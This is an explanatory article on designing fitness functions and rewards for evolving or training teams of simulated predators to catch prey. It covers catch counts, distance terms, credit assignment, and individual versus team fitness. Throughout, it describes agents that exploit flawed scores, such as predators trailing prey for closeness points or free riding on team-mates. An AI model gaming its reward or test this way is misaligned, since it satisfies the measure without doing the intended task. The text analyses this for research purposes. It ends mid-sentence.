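# Fitness functions for evolving cooperative agents, and the unintended strategies they can reward

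## What is a fitness function, and what does it mean to evolve a team?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and builds the next population from altered copies of those that scored best. The fitness function is the rule that turns what a candidate did in a test into a score. Engineers use such algorithms to design controllers for robots and simulated animals, among other things. When several controllers have to work together, the designer must also decide how the team's shared result counts toward each member's score. Much of the research on that question uses test problems in which simulated predators hunt a prey.

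### One generation, step by step

Suppose we want to evolve a single predator on a grid, and a small neural network chooses its moves. The network has two inputs (how many squares east and how many squares north the prey is), eight hidden units and five outputs, one for each direction and one for standing still. Its connection weights and biases add up to 69 adjustable numbers, which, listed in a row, are its genome. This kind of search is called neuroevolution. Evolution, rather than training on examples, sets the weights and, in some systems, the layout of the network.

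The algorithm starts with, say, 100 genomes full of random numbers. It first evaluates each genome by loading it into the network, putting the predator on the grid with a prey, and letting the two move for a fixed number of turns. It repeats this from several starting positions, because a poor controller can look excellent if it happens to start right beside the prey. The fitness function then takes the record of all of a genome's trials and returns one number, such as the share that ended in a catch.

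Then the program selects parents. In the simplest scheme it sorts the genomes by score and keeps the top 20. In tournament selection it draws a few genomes at random, keeps the best one, and repeats this until it has enough. Both schemes use only the order of the scores, so the fitness function affects selection only through how it ranks behaviours. Doubling every score, for example, would not change which parents are chosen.

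Recombination creates a child by taking the number at each of the 69 positions from one of two parents. Two neural networks can hunt equally well with their hidden units in a different order, but a mixture of the two may hunt badly, so some neuroevolution systems skip recombination. Mutation then adds a small random amount to some of the child's numbers. The children replace the old population and the loop repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

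The score determines only how many copies a genome leaves, so the network gets no feedback on which of its moves were mistakes.

### Fitness and reward

Reinforcement learning, the other main way to train agents by trial and error, uses a finer signal. The learner receives a reward at every time step, though often the reward is zero, and tries to make the total as large as possible. The usual total is a discounted sum,

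G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Fitness has no such internal timing. It is a single value, F = f(everything that happened in the trials), and it arrives when the trials are over.

The difference affects how each method learns. *Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 2000), a survey of machine learning for groups of agents, describes how a typical reinforcement learner handles a delayed reward by passing it back to the earlier states and actions that led to it. An evolutionary algorithm scores each genome as a whole, without working out which moves earned the score, so it needs a great many trials.

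Rewards and fitness are easy to convert into each other. A designer can add up the rewards from a trial and use the sum as its fitness, or give the fitness as a single reward on the last time step. Either way, someone has to write a formula for good behaviour, and the method then pushes up the formula's value. A formula that rewards the wrong behaviour will do that under both methods, so lessons about badly designed rewards often apply to fitness functions too.

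### The pursuit task

In a pursuit task, several predators must catch one or more prey that a lone predator cannot easily catch. The task goes back to Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala (1986), in *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources*, a technical report from Boeing's computing division. Usually four predators chase one prey on a grid of squares, and they succeed when they surround the prey so that it has no free square to move to. In a common version, the grid wraps around to form a torus, so an agent that walks off any side reappears on the opposite side. This makes the hunt harder because, as Stone and Veloso note, fewer than four predators can trap the prey against a side or in a corner when the grid has walls.

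Experimenters have varied nearly everything else, including whether agents may move diagonally, whether they move simultaneously or in turn, how far they see, whether they can communicate, and what counts as a catch. Two papers on the pursuit task may therefore be about rather different problems. The prey's behaviour makes an especially large difference.

In the original version, the prey moved in a random direction each turn instead of fleeing, and sometimes stood still to imitate an animal slower than its hunters. Very simple rules work against such prey. In 1992, Richard Korf gave each predator an attraction to the prey and a repulsion from the other predators, so they tended to approach from different sides. Stone and Veloso describe this rule as very successful, especially on grids that allowed diagonal moves or had hexagonal cells. Korf concluded that explicit cooperation is rarely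 necessary, at least in this task.

In many later versions, the prey moves away from whichever predator is nearest. If both animals cover one square per turn, a predator five squares behind is still five squares behind after a hundred turns, and on a grid without edges the prey never reaches a wall. If the prey stood still one turn in ten, the same predator would close the gap in about fifty turns. Sun, Lyu and Shi (2019) note in *Cooperative coevolution of real predator robots and virtual robots* that, in an infinite world, predators never catch a prey that runs in a straight line at their own speed once it has slipped out of their ring.

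On a torus, the predators can catch the prey only if at least one of them stops following it. On a grid 30 squares across, a predator five squares behind the prey is also 25 squares in front of it in the other direction. If that predator turns around, the 25-square gap shrinks by two squares a turn. A prey that flees the nearest predator will then swerve, so the other predators need to be where it is likely to go.

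Predators that all chase the prey also get in each other's way. Stone and Veloso describe a rule that Stephens and Merx tried in 1990, in which each predator headed for the nearest of the four squares beside the prey. The predators could not see one another, so two might head for the same square and block each other, and the rule did poorly.

The clearest failure of greedy chasing came from a 1996 experiment in which Thomas Haynes and Sandip Sen evolved the prey as well as the predators. One prey emerged that always escaped, just by moving in a straight line. Korf's rule could not catch it, and the evolved predators could not catch it reliably, even after further evolution against it. Haynes, Sen and colleagues write in *Evolving Multiagent Coordination Strategies with Genetic Programming* that the result surprised them. Haynes and Sen's explanation was that Korf's rule had depended on the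 prey's random steps, which kept the prey in one neighbourhood.

That explanation is convincing for Korf's rule, but less so as a judgement of how hard the task is, because a solution is easy to describe. One predator stops in the prey's path and stays there while the others close in. Stone and Veloso raised this objection in 2000 and suspected that either the evolutionary search was poorly run or the agents had too little ability to reason about past positions. Later experiments give their view some support but do not repeat the original test. In *Selection Pressures in Evolutionary Computation*, Rollins describes teams, evolved on a torus, that used one predator as a blocker and herded the prey towards it. Sun and colleagues reported reliable capture of four types of prey in 2019, but on a grid with walls, where prey cannot run in a straight line for long.

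### From one genome to a team

The simplest way to evolve a team is to give every member a copy of the same genome, which makes the team homogeneous. For example, four predators controlled by copies of one network approach their prey from different sides only because they started in different places. Identical agents with identical inputs would act identically, so any division of labour has to come from differences in what they sense. In a heterogeneous team, the members have different genomes, so one predator can inherit a tendency to ambush prey while the others inherit a tendency to chase it.

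Heterogeneous teams need more bookkeeping, and one solution is to treat the whole team as a single candidate. Haynes and colleagues did this in 1995. Each individual in their population was a set of four programs, one for each predator, and the algorithm scored and copied the four as a unit. The four programs always hunted with the same partners. Stone and Veloso suggest that this can stand in for communication, since team-mates can evolve to act as if they knew each other's next moves.

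The alternative is cooperative coevolution, which gives each position in the team its own population and scores a candidate in teams drawn from all the populations. A candidate ambusher, for instance, hunts with chasers from the other populations. Yong and Miikkulainen (2010), in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, define coevolution as the evolution of several individuals whose fitness evaluations interact. It is competitive when one agent's loss is another's gain, as with predators and prey, and cooperative when the agents succeed or fail together. Rollins and Schrum (2017) added cooperative coevolution to an existing neuroevolution program so that they could evolve predators in separate subpopulations.

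The algorithm of Sun and colleagues shows the mechanics of the scoring. Each predator i has its own subpopulation. To score candidate c for that place, the program takes the current team, puts c in place of predator i, leaves everyone else alone, and applies the fitness function to the result:

F(c) = f(p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, c, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the current members. Their candidates are positions for a predator's next step and not neural networks, but the substitution works the same way for a network. The number that comes out describes a whole team, although the algorithm attaches it to c alone. A fine ambusher among three hopeless chasers gets a low score, and a useless one may get a high score among experts. Trying each candidate with several sets of partners reduces this element of luck, at the price of more trials.

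Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. If three predators drive the prey for fifty turns and a fourth, waiting in its path, makes the catch, the designer has to decide how much credit to give each predator. Reinforcement learning has a form of the same problem. Stone and Veloso point out that when one agent's action leads to a reward for a different agent, the one that acted may have no way of reinforcing what it did. Evolving the prey alongside the predators makes the predators' scores harder to interpret, because a rise may mean only that the prey has become worse at escaping.

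Poor credit assignment allows free riding, which means benefiting from team-mates' work while contributing little or nothing. A predator free rides when it hangs back, lets the others chase down the prey, and gets the same score as they do. How easy this is depends partly on what counts as a catch. If a team of four predators must fill all four squares around the prey, an absent predator prevents the catch and lowers its own score along with everyone else's. If only one predator has to touch the prey, the others can stay away and still get the same score as the one that makes the catch.

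### The score and the aim

The designer wants predators that hunt well together, but no program can measure that directly, so the designer picks quantities that a program can measure. Rollins and Schrum, for example, used the number of prey caught and the distances between predators and prey. Selection acts on the score computed from these measurements, so genomes that score better reproduce more, whether or not they produce the behaviour the designer intended.

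The networks in the first generation are random, and on a hard version of the task all 100 of them may catch nothing. If the fitness function counts only catches, every score is then zero and parents are chosen at random. This is a strong practical reason to reward something easier, such as getting close to the prey, but closeness is only loosely related to cooperation. A predator that trails a fleeing prey for the whole trial, always two squares behind, stays close without ever catching it. A strategy that raises the measured fitness without doing what the designer intended is called a shortcut.

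The trials can make a fitness score misleading, just as the formula can. Korf's rule more or less solved the hunting task when it was scored on how often it caught a randomly moving prey. The count of catches was accurate, but that prey stayed in one area. Four years later, the rule failed against a prey that ran in a straight line.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An evolutionary algorithm makes its fitness function the target from the first generation and tests thousands of genomes against it, so a flaw that would hardly matter in an occasional measurement can determine which genomes take over the population.

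## How is success measured when a team of predators hunts prey?

The most direct measure of a hunt is the number of catches, and researchers sometimes use it alone when they only want to evaluate hunters that are already trained. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), a test of how well groups of language models coordinate, gives points only for catches, one each time agents or walls fill all four squares around the prey. The prey, which tries to move two squares a round, then reappears somewhere else and the hunt continues.

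Breeding hunters from random networks is harder because the score has to separate hopeless teams from slightly better ones. If a random team catches a fleeing prey in one trial out of 10,000, and each of 100 teams gets six trials, about 94% of generations will contain no catch, and selection in those generations will be random. When a catch does happen, it probably depends more on where the animals started than on the team's genomes, so the team's offspring are unlikely to repeat it.

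Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, which is called sparse reward. *SCoUT* (2026), a study of communication in large groups of agents, gives 5.0 points to each pursuer that helps surround an evader and nothing for anything else, and calls this "a very sparse reward environment". But its evaders move at random and are numerous (8 for 20 pursuers in the smallest setting, 40 for 100 in the largest), so accidental captures should be much more common than with a single prey that runs away.

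A count of catches also becomes uninformative once the teams are good. Six trials allow only seven different totals, and when most teams catch the prey all six times, they have the same score again.

### Giving points to hunts that fail

Designers usually break the early ties by rewarding partial progress, most often closeness to the prey. Even poor hunters differ in how close they get, so selection can act from the first generation. But each measure of progress reflects an assumption about what good hunting looks like.

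The simplest measure is the distance between predator and prey when the trial ends. This treats being close at one rather arbitrary moment as a sign that the hunt was going well. Distance also leaves out direction, so a predator trailing two squares behind the prey gets the same score as one two squares in front of it, which may be about to make a catch.

Summing each predator's distance from the prey over the whole trial keeps the score from depending only on the final moment. This favours predators that approach early and stay close. A predator that takes a detour to cut off the prey loses points at every step, and regains them only if the detour leads to a catch.

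In the 1990s, Haynes and colleagues evolved predator programs using a fitness function that rewarded closeness to the prey and gave bonuses for surrounding it. Their training hunts lasted 100 steps on a torus of 30 by 30 squares, and the prey moved at 90 percent of the predators' speed. Tavakoli Naeini (2014), in *A Methodology to Evolve Cooperation in Pursuit Domain using Genetic Network Programming*, describes this fitness function and reuses its design. After every step, the function measures each predator's Manhattan distance from the prey (the number of columns plus rows between them), and teams that stay close score higher. When the hunt ends, the function adds a reward for each predator on one of the four squares beside the prey, and a further bonus if the team has captured it.

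The bonus for occupying a square beside the prey counts a partly closed ring as progress towards a closed one. That is reasonable when capture requires all four squares, since three predators in place leave only one gap to fill. It would make less sense if a single predator could catch the prey by moving onto it, because a predator running directly behind the prey would collect the bonus without blocking any escape route.

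Time to capture is another common measure. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, a 2025 comparison of methods for evolving predators and prey against each other, bases a predator robot's fitness on how quickly it touches the prey. This separates good hunters from very good ones, which a count of catches cannot do. On its own, it doesn't break the early ties, because every hunter that fails uses up the whole trial and gets the same score.

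A designer can also keep the score the same and make the prey easier to catch. Evolution starts with a prey that stands still or moves slowly, and the designer speeds it up as the predators improve. This makes catches common enough to guide selection from early on. The method assumes that strategies for catching a slow prey are a step towards catching a fast one, which is only partly true, because plain chasing catches a slow prey but fails once the prey is as fast as the predators.

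### A formula that puts catches first

Points for closeness create a problem of their own, since a team might collect so many of them that catching the prey hardly matters. Yong and Miikkulainen, in *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, a technical report from 2001, avoided this within each trial by scoring failed and successful hunts differently:

f = (d₀ − dₑ)/10 if the prey escapes,

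f = (200 − dₑ)/10 if a predator catches it.

Here d₀ is the predators' average distance from the prey at the start of the trial, and dₑ is their average distance at the end. Three predators hunted one prey on a torus of 100 by 100 squares, and a predator caught the prey by moving onto its square.

A successful hunt always scores more than a failed one under this formula. Counting distance in steps by the shortest way round the board, no two squares are more than 50 columns and 50 rows apart, so no distance exceeds 100. A failed team therefore scores below 10, because scoring 10 would require every predator to start 100 steps away and end on the prey's square, which would be a catch. In a successful hunt, the catching predator is at distance 0 and the other two are at most 100 steps away, so dₑ is at most about 67 and the score is at least 13.3. Any constant above about 167 would have kept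 every successful score above every failed one.

The guarantee applies only to single trials. Yong and Miikkulainen averaged each team's scores over six trials, and a team that never catches the prey can have a higher average than one that does. Suppose one team starts every trial 50 squares from the prey and ends two squares from it, without a catch. It scores 4.8 each time. Another team catches the prey once, which earns 18 points if its members end 20 squares away on average. In the other five trials it ends as far from the prey as it began and scores zero. Its average is 3.0, so it ranks below the first team. With two such catches, it would average 6.0 and rank first.

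Yong and Miikkulainen left the starting distance out of the score after a catch so that a team would not gain or lose from where the prey began. They included it after a failure to measure how much ground the predators had covered. They left out time because they expected all successful hunts to take about equally long, since at least one predator has to travel far enough to approach the prey from the other side. That reasoning depends on their board and the prey's speed, and it would not apply to a task that can be won quickly or slowly.

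They also started with a stationary prey and sped it up over five stages until it moved as fast as the predators. Each new stage began when a team could consistently solve the current one. They did this because predators that start with the hardest version rarely get near the prey, so they get little practice at manoeuvring close to it. They used the same formula in all five stages, which made progress easy to follow.

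The predators started together in one corner, and the prey started at a random place. The prey always ran directly away from the nearest predator, and the team had 150 moves to catch it. Each predator's network had ten hidden neurons, each drawn from its own subpopulation. In every cycle, the program assembled networks from randomly chosen neurons, ran 1,000 trials of six hunts each, and gave the team's average score to every neuron that had taken part. All three predators therefore received team fitness.

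To compare methods, Yong and Miikkulainen used a separate test that ignored distance. They divided the board into nine areas and started the prey once in the middle of each. A team had learned the task reasonably well if it caught the prey seven times, and had solved it if it caught the prey all nine times. By this standard, three separately evolved networks did substantially better than one large network controlling all three predators. Predators also did better when they saw only the prey than when they saw their teammates too. Yong and Miikkulainen attributed this to each predator having settled into a role that the others could rely on.

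The comparison of separate networks with a single controller rests on only five runs of each method, but it is still relevant to how much a fitness function needs to specify. The formula contains no term for roles, blocking or approaching from different sides, yet cooperation raised fitness because chasing alone could not catch this prey.

### The value of the last step

In Yong and Miikkulainen's formula for failed hunts, every step towards the prey is worth the same. Chen and Gao (2020), in *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World*, tried a score of this kind when evolving three wheeled robots to catch a fourth in an arena four metres square. Each predator scored a constant minus d, its own final distance from the prey. They wrote that predators tend to take easy points under this score by staying close to the prey without catching it. Chen and Gao then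 replaced it with 1/d to distinguish "close" from "extremely close".

The following figures, in arbitrary units of distance, show how much a predator gains by ending a trial one unit nearer.

| Change in final distance | Gain under constant − d | Gain under 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 19 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 10 to 9 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 5 to 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under 1/d, moving from a distance of 2 to 1 raises fitness 190 times as much as moving from 20 to 19. Whether selection therefore favors the last step much more strongly depends on how the program picks parents. In a single trial, both formulas rank predators in the same order, with the nearest first, so switching between them would change nothing under rank or tournament selection.

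The formulas can rank controllers differently when the program averages several trials. Suppose one controller ends every trial 5 units from the prey, while another ends one trial in four at distance 1 and the other three at distance 15. With 30 − d, the first averages 25 and the second 18.5, so the first gets more children. With 1/d, the first averages 0.2 and the second 0.3, so the order reverses, because one very close approach makes up for several bad trials. The 1/d formula suits a task in which near misses are worthless, because a controller that sometimes reaches the prey may be a better starting point than one that never does.

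The size of the scores also matters when a program assigns offspring in proportion to fitness instead of by rank. NEAT, the neuroevolution method that Chen and Gao used, does something like this when it divides the next generation among groups of similar networks.

The drawback of 1/d appears at the start of evolution, when most predators are far from the prey. Moving from distance 20 to 19 in every trial raises the average score by 0.003, while a single accidental meeting at distance 1 in ten trials raises it by almost 0.1, which easily hides the real improvement. Counting catches has some of the same trouble. On a grid, 1/d is also undefined for the predator that catches the prey, because its distance is 0. Using 1/(d + 1) would fix this.

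Yong and Miikkulainen's formula instead gives a catch extra value through a jump in the score at the moment of capture. A predator that nearly reaches the prey gets none of that jump, whereas 1/d rises steeply over the last few steps and so rewards near misses. Rewarding near misses helps if they usually develop into catches, but otherwise does harm.

Chen and Gao call the difference between the two scores huge, but they base this on preliminary experiments and give no figures. When the predators they evolved with 1/d hunted a prey that people steered by keyboard, the prey survived for an average of 8.43 seconds in simulation and 21.59 seconds against real robots. This may be partly because the real robots received fewer camera images per second and sometimes turned too far. Whichever formula is used, a score from simulated hunts measures only how well a controller performs in the simulator.

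### Adding knowledge of the task

All these formulas measure distance as if nothing stood between predator and prey. In *On Customizing Evolutionary Learning of Agent Behavior* (2004), Denzinger and Schur examined what happens when a designer puts more knowledge of a particular hunt into the score. Their hunters could move in eight directions on a 30-by-30 grid and had 200 turns to win. Each hunter's genome was a list of example situations, each paired with an action, and the hunter took the action paired with the example most like its current situation.

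Their basic fitness function rewarded low scores. A winning team's score was the number of turns it had needed. A losing team's score was the sum of the distances between hunters and prey over all 200 turns. When hunter and prey each occupy one square, a hunter that never reaches the prey is at least one square away on every turn, so a failure scores at least 200 and a success at most 200. Successes therefore rank first, as they do in Yong and Miikkulainen's formula, but this function also ranks them by speed.

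Denzinger and Schur ran the evolutionary search many times with each version of the score and counted how often it found a winning strategy. They first tested three distance measures with one hunter and one prey. The search succeeded in 79 of 100 runs with Manhattan distance, 84 with straight-line distance, and 90 with the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. This surprised them because they considered the last measure the crudest, and they concluded that greater precision does not necessarily help.

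The result fits equally well with the view that a distance measure should match the way the agents move. An agent that can move diagonally needs exactly as many turns to reach a square as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so the measure treated as crude is exact for this game, while Manhattan distance counts a diagonal step as two. The difference between 79 and 84 successes is also small enough to be chance in samples of 100, and even the difference between 79 and 90 is not overwhelming evidence. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against precise measures.

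Adding missing information to the score made a much larger difference. When an obstacle lies between hunter and prey, the hunter must first move away from the prey, so a score based on distance gets worse even though the hunter is on the right path. Denzinger and Schur replaced distance with a weighted count of the squares along simple right-angled routes to the prey. An empty square counted as 1, a square with a moving agent as 10, and a square with an obstacle as 15. A hunter could now improve its score by moving to a square with a clear path to the prey, even if that square was farther away.

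The table shows how often the search succeeded with Manhattan distance alone and with the added knowledge. The figures for blocked paths combine two routes to the prey. In the figures for facing the prey, facing and distance have equal weight.

| Knowledge added to the score | Hunt | Distance alone | With added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked paths | One hunter, obstacle, prey that stands still (first layout) | 65% | 88% |
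| Blocked paths | The same task, second layout | 55% | 92% |
| Blocked paths | Small hunter must get past an L-shaped partner | 77% | 100% |
| Blocked paths | Large partner blocks one of two passages | 10% | 37% |
| Facing the prey | Hunter must turn to fit its "nose" into a gap | 36% | 68% |
| Prey close together | One hunter must catch two prey in the same turn | 14% | 41% |

The two hunts with partners are the closest to real teamwork. In one, the prey flees into a corner, and if the L-shaped hunter gets there first, its body shields the prey from the small hunter. The team wins only if the small hunter goes past. With the new score, the hunters found a way to do this in all 30 runs, in less than half as many generations as before. In the other hunt, the large partner did not learn and always moved straight towards the prey, so the small hunter had to discover the second passage by itself.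 It succeeded in 11 of 30 runs with the new score, up from 3.

In the experiment with the turning hunter, success depended heavily on a seemingly harmless detail: which fixed point on the hunter's body the program used to measure distance. Before Denzinger and Schur added any knowledge, the search succeeded in 36 percent of runs with the point in the hunter's nose and 75 percent with it on the hunter's back. Adding a term for facing the prey raised the success rate to 68 percent for the nose, but only to 77 percent for the back.

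The weight of the added term also affected success. When Denzinger and Schur made the term for facing the prey ten times as heavy, success fell from 68 to 55 percent, and at a hundred times it fell to 45 percent. With the measuring point on the back, both heavier weights did worse than distance alone. But in the task with two prey, success kept rising as the researchers increased the weight of the term for keeping the prey together, up to the largest value they tried. A likely reason is that two prey have to be close together for one hunter to catch both at once, while a hunter can face its prey without getting any closer to winning.

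These percentages describe how easily a search with a limited budget, often only 10 or 30 generations, finds one winning strategy from one starting position. They do not show that the resulting hunters are better. Among hunters that did win, those bred with the added knowledge often took longer. Denzinger and Schur also recognised the objection that, with this approach, a designer who must decide which features of a hunt deserve points may only have replaced the job of inventing a strategy with the more obscure one of inventing a score that leads to it.

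Designers can avoid choosing weights, such as how many squares of distance a catch is worth, by keeping the measures separate. Rollins and Schrum gave each subpopulation of predators separate fitness functions for catches and for distances, and used an algorithm that compares controllers on all of them at once. One controller counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Many pairs of controllers therefore have no clear winner. A predator that stays close but never catches anything can survive alongside one that sometimes catches prey, because it scores better on distance.

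### From detailed scores to bare outcomes

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) surveys the functions used to evolve robot controllers and ranks them by how much the designer must know about the solution beforehand. Those that require the most knowledge use examples of correct behaviour as training data, which the designer has to supply, while those that require the least measure only whether the robot achieved the task.

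The number of catches and the time to capture are both at the outcome-only end of this scale. Yong and Miikkulainen's formula is close to that end, since it uses distance only to separate hunts with the same result. The function of Haynes and colleagues is more detailed because it specifies the squares where the predators should end up. Denzinger and Schur's terms for blocked paths and for facing the prey are more detailed still. More detail lets selection favor some teams over others earlier, but it also ties the search more closely to the designer's idea of how to hunt, which may be wrong.

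Slowing the prey does not fit neatly on the scale, because the score can still be a simple count of catches while the designer uses their knowledge to order the tasks.

Recent work on pursuit mostly uses reinforcement learning, with rewards made up of much the same terms. In *M²GRPO* (2026), which trains simulated underwater robots, a pursuer receives 12 points when it comes within capture range and loses 0.35 times its distance from the evader at every step. It also loses points for going too near the edge of the map. Over a trial, the distance penalty adds up like the summed distance that Denzinger and Schur gave to losing teams. A pursuer that stays one unit farther from the evader for 34 steps loses about as many points as it would gain from a capture.

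Other recent rewards pay for progress instead of position. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 20 predators hunt 10 prey on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Each predator pays a small penalty for every time step, shares a capture reward with any others on the same prey's square, and earns points for getting closer to the nearest prey. If a reward pays for the reduction in distance at each step, and the agent pursues the same prey throughout, everything between the first distance and the last cancels out:

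(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = d₀ − dₜ.

Without discounting, the points add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Yong and Miikkulainen used the same measure for failed hunts in 2001, but divided it by ten and averaged it over the predators. The other difference is that the reinforcement learner gets the points one step at a time.

In some tasks, an agent should not get too close to its target. *DSGN* (2026) studies agents that must watch over several sites and contain evaders at the same time, and reports that this objective cannot be used directly as a learning signal. It instead rewards an agent for approaching the nearest evader it can see until it reaches a set distance, and penalizes it for coming any nearer. A score based on final distance, such as 1/d, would reward these agents for moving closer than that.

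*Less is More* (2026), which trains teams to pursue a target in three dimensions without communicating, also ties rewards to distance. A pursuer earns the full reward for moving in a useful direction when it is within 40 metres of the target, a shrinking reward between 40 and 80 metres, and nothing beyond that. It shares the credit for a capture only if it is within 60 metres, the distance at which pursuers can reliably observe the target. These cut-offs are meant to keep distant agents from being rewarded for captures they didn't contribute to.

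Designers still find many of the numbers in such formulas by trial and error. *M²GRPO* chose its coefficients with small pilot runs. Ćetković, Tošić and Vake (2025), who use NEAT to evolve simulated animals, started with a fitness function that rewarded survival and, after some experimenting, combined survival time with food eaten and, for carnivores, attacks. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a reward for catching the target with a penalty for being far from it, with weights tuned until the drones behaved as intended. It gives neither side a reward when its opponent crashes, so that the drones learn to chase and escape instead of forcing each other into the ground.

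## Should a predator be rewarded for its own catches or for the team's?

After deciding what counts as good hunting, a designer must choose whether to score each predator or the whole team. Individual fitness scores an agent on its own actions, while team fitness gives every member the team's score. Suppose one predator turns the prey back, another catches it, and a third stands still throughout. Individual fitness credits only the catcher, while team fitness credits all three equally.

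### The case for team fitness

Suppose three predators all chase the prey, catch it in 40 percent of trials, and each make a third of the catches. If each is rewarded only for its own catches, its fitness is about 0.13 catches per trial. One of them then mutates into a blocker. The team's success rate doubles to 80 percent, but the blocker makes only a tenth of the catches, so its individual fitness falls to 0.08 and selection works against it. If it is rewarded for the team's catches instead, its fitness rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and selection favors it. The designer doesn't need to know what blocking is, because anything that helps the team catch prey raises team fitness.

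In *The role of reward structure, coordination mechanism and net return*, Rajagopalan, Rawal and colleagues (2011) compared individual and team rewards using teams of three simulated hyenas on a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrapped around. The hyenas hunted four "zebras" that ran directly away from the nearest hyena at the same speed, so a hyena could not catch one by following it. Each catch earned 150 points, either for the hyena that made it or for each of the three. The researchers also varied whether the hyenas could sense one another's positions.

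| What the hyenas sense | Only the catcher gets the points | All three get the points |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras only | Little cooperation, slow to evolve | Systematic cooperation from early on |
| Zebras and each other | Better cooperation, which evolves gradually | Effective cooperation, which evolves fast |

When the hyenas shared the points but could not sense each other, one usually stayed in place while the other two chased a zebra towards it. Individual reward made this strategy slower to evolve but did not prevent it. Rajagopalan, whose dissertation reprints the study, notes that hyenas with individual rewards used one another to improve their own scores. A hyena that can see where the others are chasing a zebra can place itself where the zebra will run.

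Sharing the reward did not always produce cooperation. In two further experiments there were four slower "gazelles", each worth 100 points to the hyena that caught it, and one zebra that earned points for all three hyenas. When the zebra was worth 150 points to each hyena, they hunted gazelles alone and cooperation did not evolve. When it was worth 450, they hunted the zebra together and then went back to the gazelles. The larger reward is more than the 400 points a hyena could earn by catching all four gazelles itself, so the experiment shows that a large enough shared reward produces cooperation, but not how large it has to be.

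Reinforcement learning can produce a similar division of labour. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained one, two or three predators against a prey that was also learning. Each agent had its own network and lost a point for leaving a square arena. A capture earned one point, either for the catcher alone or for every predator. When predators could accelerate as fast as the prey, even a lone predator caught it almost every time, so the interesting results come from predators with only 80 percent of the prey's acceleration.

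Two slow predators ran at the prey in much the same way with individual reward, but with shared reward, one chased and the other took a different route. Tsutsui and colleagues compared maps of where each agent spent its time. The two predators' maps had correlations with the prey's map of 0.83 and 0.78 under individual reward, and 0.65 and 0.01 under shared reward.

A correlation near zero could also come from a predator that does nothing useful, but the success rates make that unlikely. If a lone predator succeeds with probability p, two that hunt independently should succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Unlike the pair with individual reward, the pair with shared reward did much better than this kind of prediction, which it could hardly have done if one predator had been idle.

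With three slow predators, however, teams did about equally well with and without sharing. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the arena's edges helped the selfish predators, which sometimes used the edges and each other's chasing to cut off the prey. A torus has no edges, so the result may not carry over to the harder version of the pursuit task.

### The case for individual fitness

Individual fitness gives selection a clearer signal than team fitness. Suppose a team's score is the sum of its three predators' contributions, and that these vary independently and by the same amount from genome to genome. In a single trial, a genome's own contribution then explains only a third of the variation in its team fitness, and the rest depends on which partners it happened to get.

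Averaging ten trials with different partners cuts the variation due to luck to a tenth and raises the genome's own share to 1/(1 + 2/10), or 83 percent. In a team of 100, the same ten trials would raise that share to only 1/(1 + 99/10), about 9 percent. Real contributions to a hunt don't simply add up, since a blocker is worthless unless somebody drives the prey towards it. But the calculation shows why team fitness becomes harder to use as teams grow, and why researchers have looked for scores, such as difference evaluations, that isolate what one agent adds to the team.

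*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones with individual rewards had a higher success rate than drones with a shared reward at all five task densities tested, which fits this argument. The gap was smaller where rewards were easy to get, and drones with a shared reward became much less successful as the grid grew. The paper attributes the advantage to the clear goal that an individual reward gives each drone. A blocker's contribution to a hunt is harder to express as an individual reward, so these results are limited evidence about pursuit.

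Rewarding each predator for its own catches gives a clearer signal, but it may make team-mates compete. If only one predator can get credit for a catch, two predators beside the same prey each gain by reaching it first, so neither has a reason to leave the catch to a better-placed partner. This does less harm when the selfish move also helps the team, as it often does in a pursuit.

### Rollins and Schrum's experiment

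The most direct comparison on the pursuit task favors individual fitness. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) evolved three predators to catch two prey on a 100-by-100 toroidal grid. Each trial lasted up to 1,000 steps. The prey were scripted to move away from the nearest predator, with ties broken at random. A predator caught a prey by landing on its square, which removed the prey from the grid. Only predators could stand still, which made it easier for them to block prey.

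Each predator came from its own subpopulation of 200 genomes and could see the offsets to both prey and both team-mates. The program tried every genome in ten randomly drawn teams, one trial per team, and averaged the scores. Evolution ran for 300 generations, and Rollins and Schrum repeated each version of the experiment 30 times.

They built the scores from two measurements. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if predator i caught prey j and 0 if it did not. Let dᵢⱼ be the Manhattan distance between them at the end of the trial, or 0 if any predator caught prey j. With predators numbered 0, 1 and 2 and prey numbered 0 and 1, the fitness functions were:

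IndCatch(i) = cᵢ₀ + cᵢ₁

TeamCatch = max(c₀₀, c₁₀, c₂₀) + max(c₀₁, c₁₁, c₂₁)

IndDist(i, j) = −dᵢⱼ

TeamDist(j) = −(d₀ⱼ + d₁ⱼ + d₂ⱼ)/3

IndCatch counts the prey that one predator caught. TeamCatch counts the prey that the team caught, and taking the maximum keeps a prey from counting twice when two predators land on it at the same time. The minus signs make shorter distances score higher. Because there are two prey, each distance function gives two scores. One version of the experiment used only the three individual scores, another only the three team scores, and a third all six.

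Earlier comparisons of individual and team selection, including one by Waibel and colleagues, had used a single fitness score. Rollins and Schrum kept the scores separate and used Pareto selection, in which a genome dominates another if it wins on at least one score and loses on none. Take three genomes with these averages:

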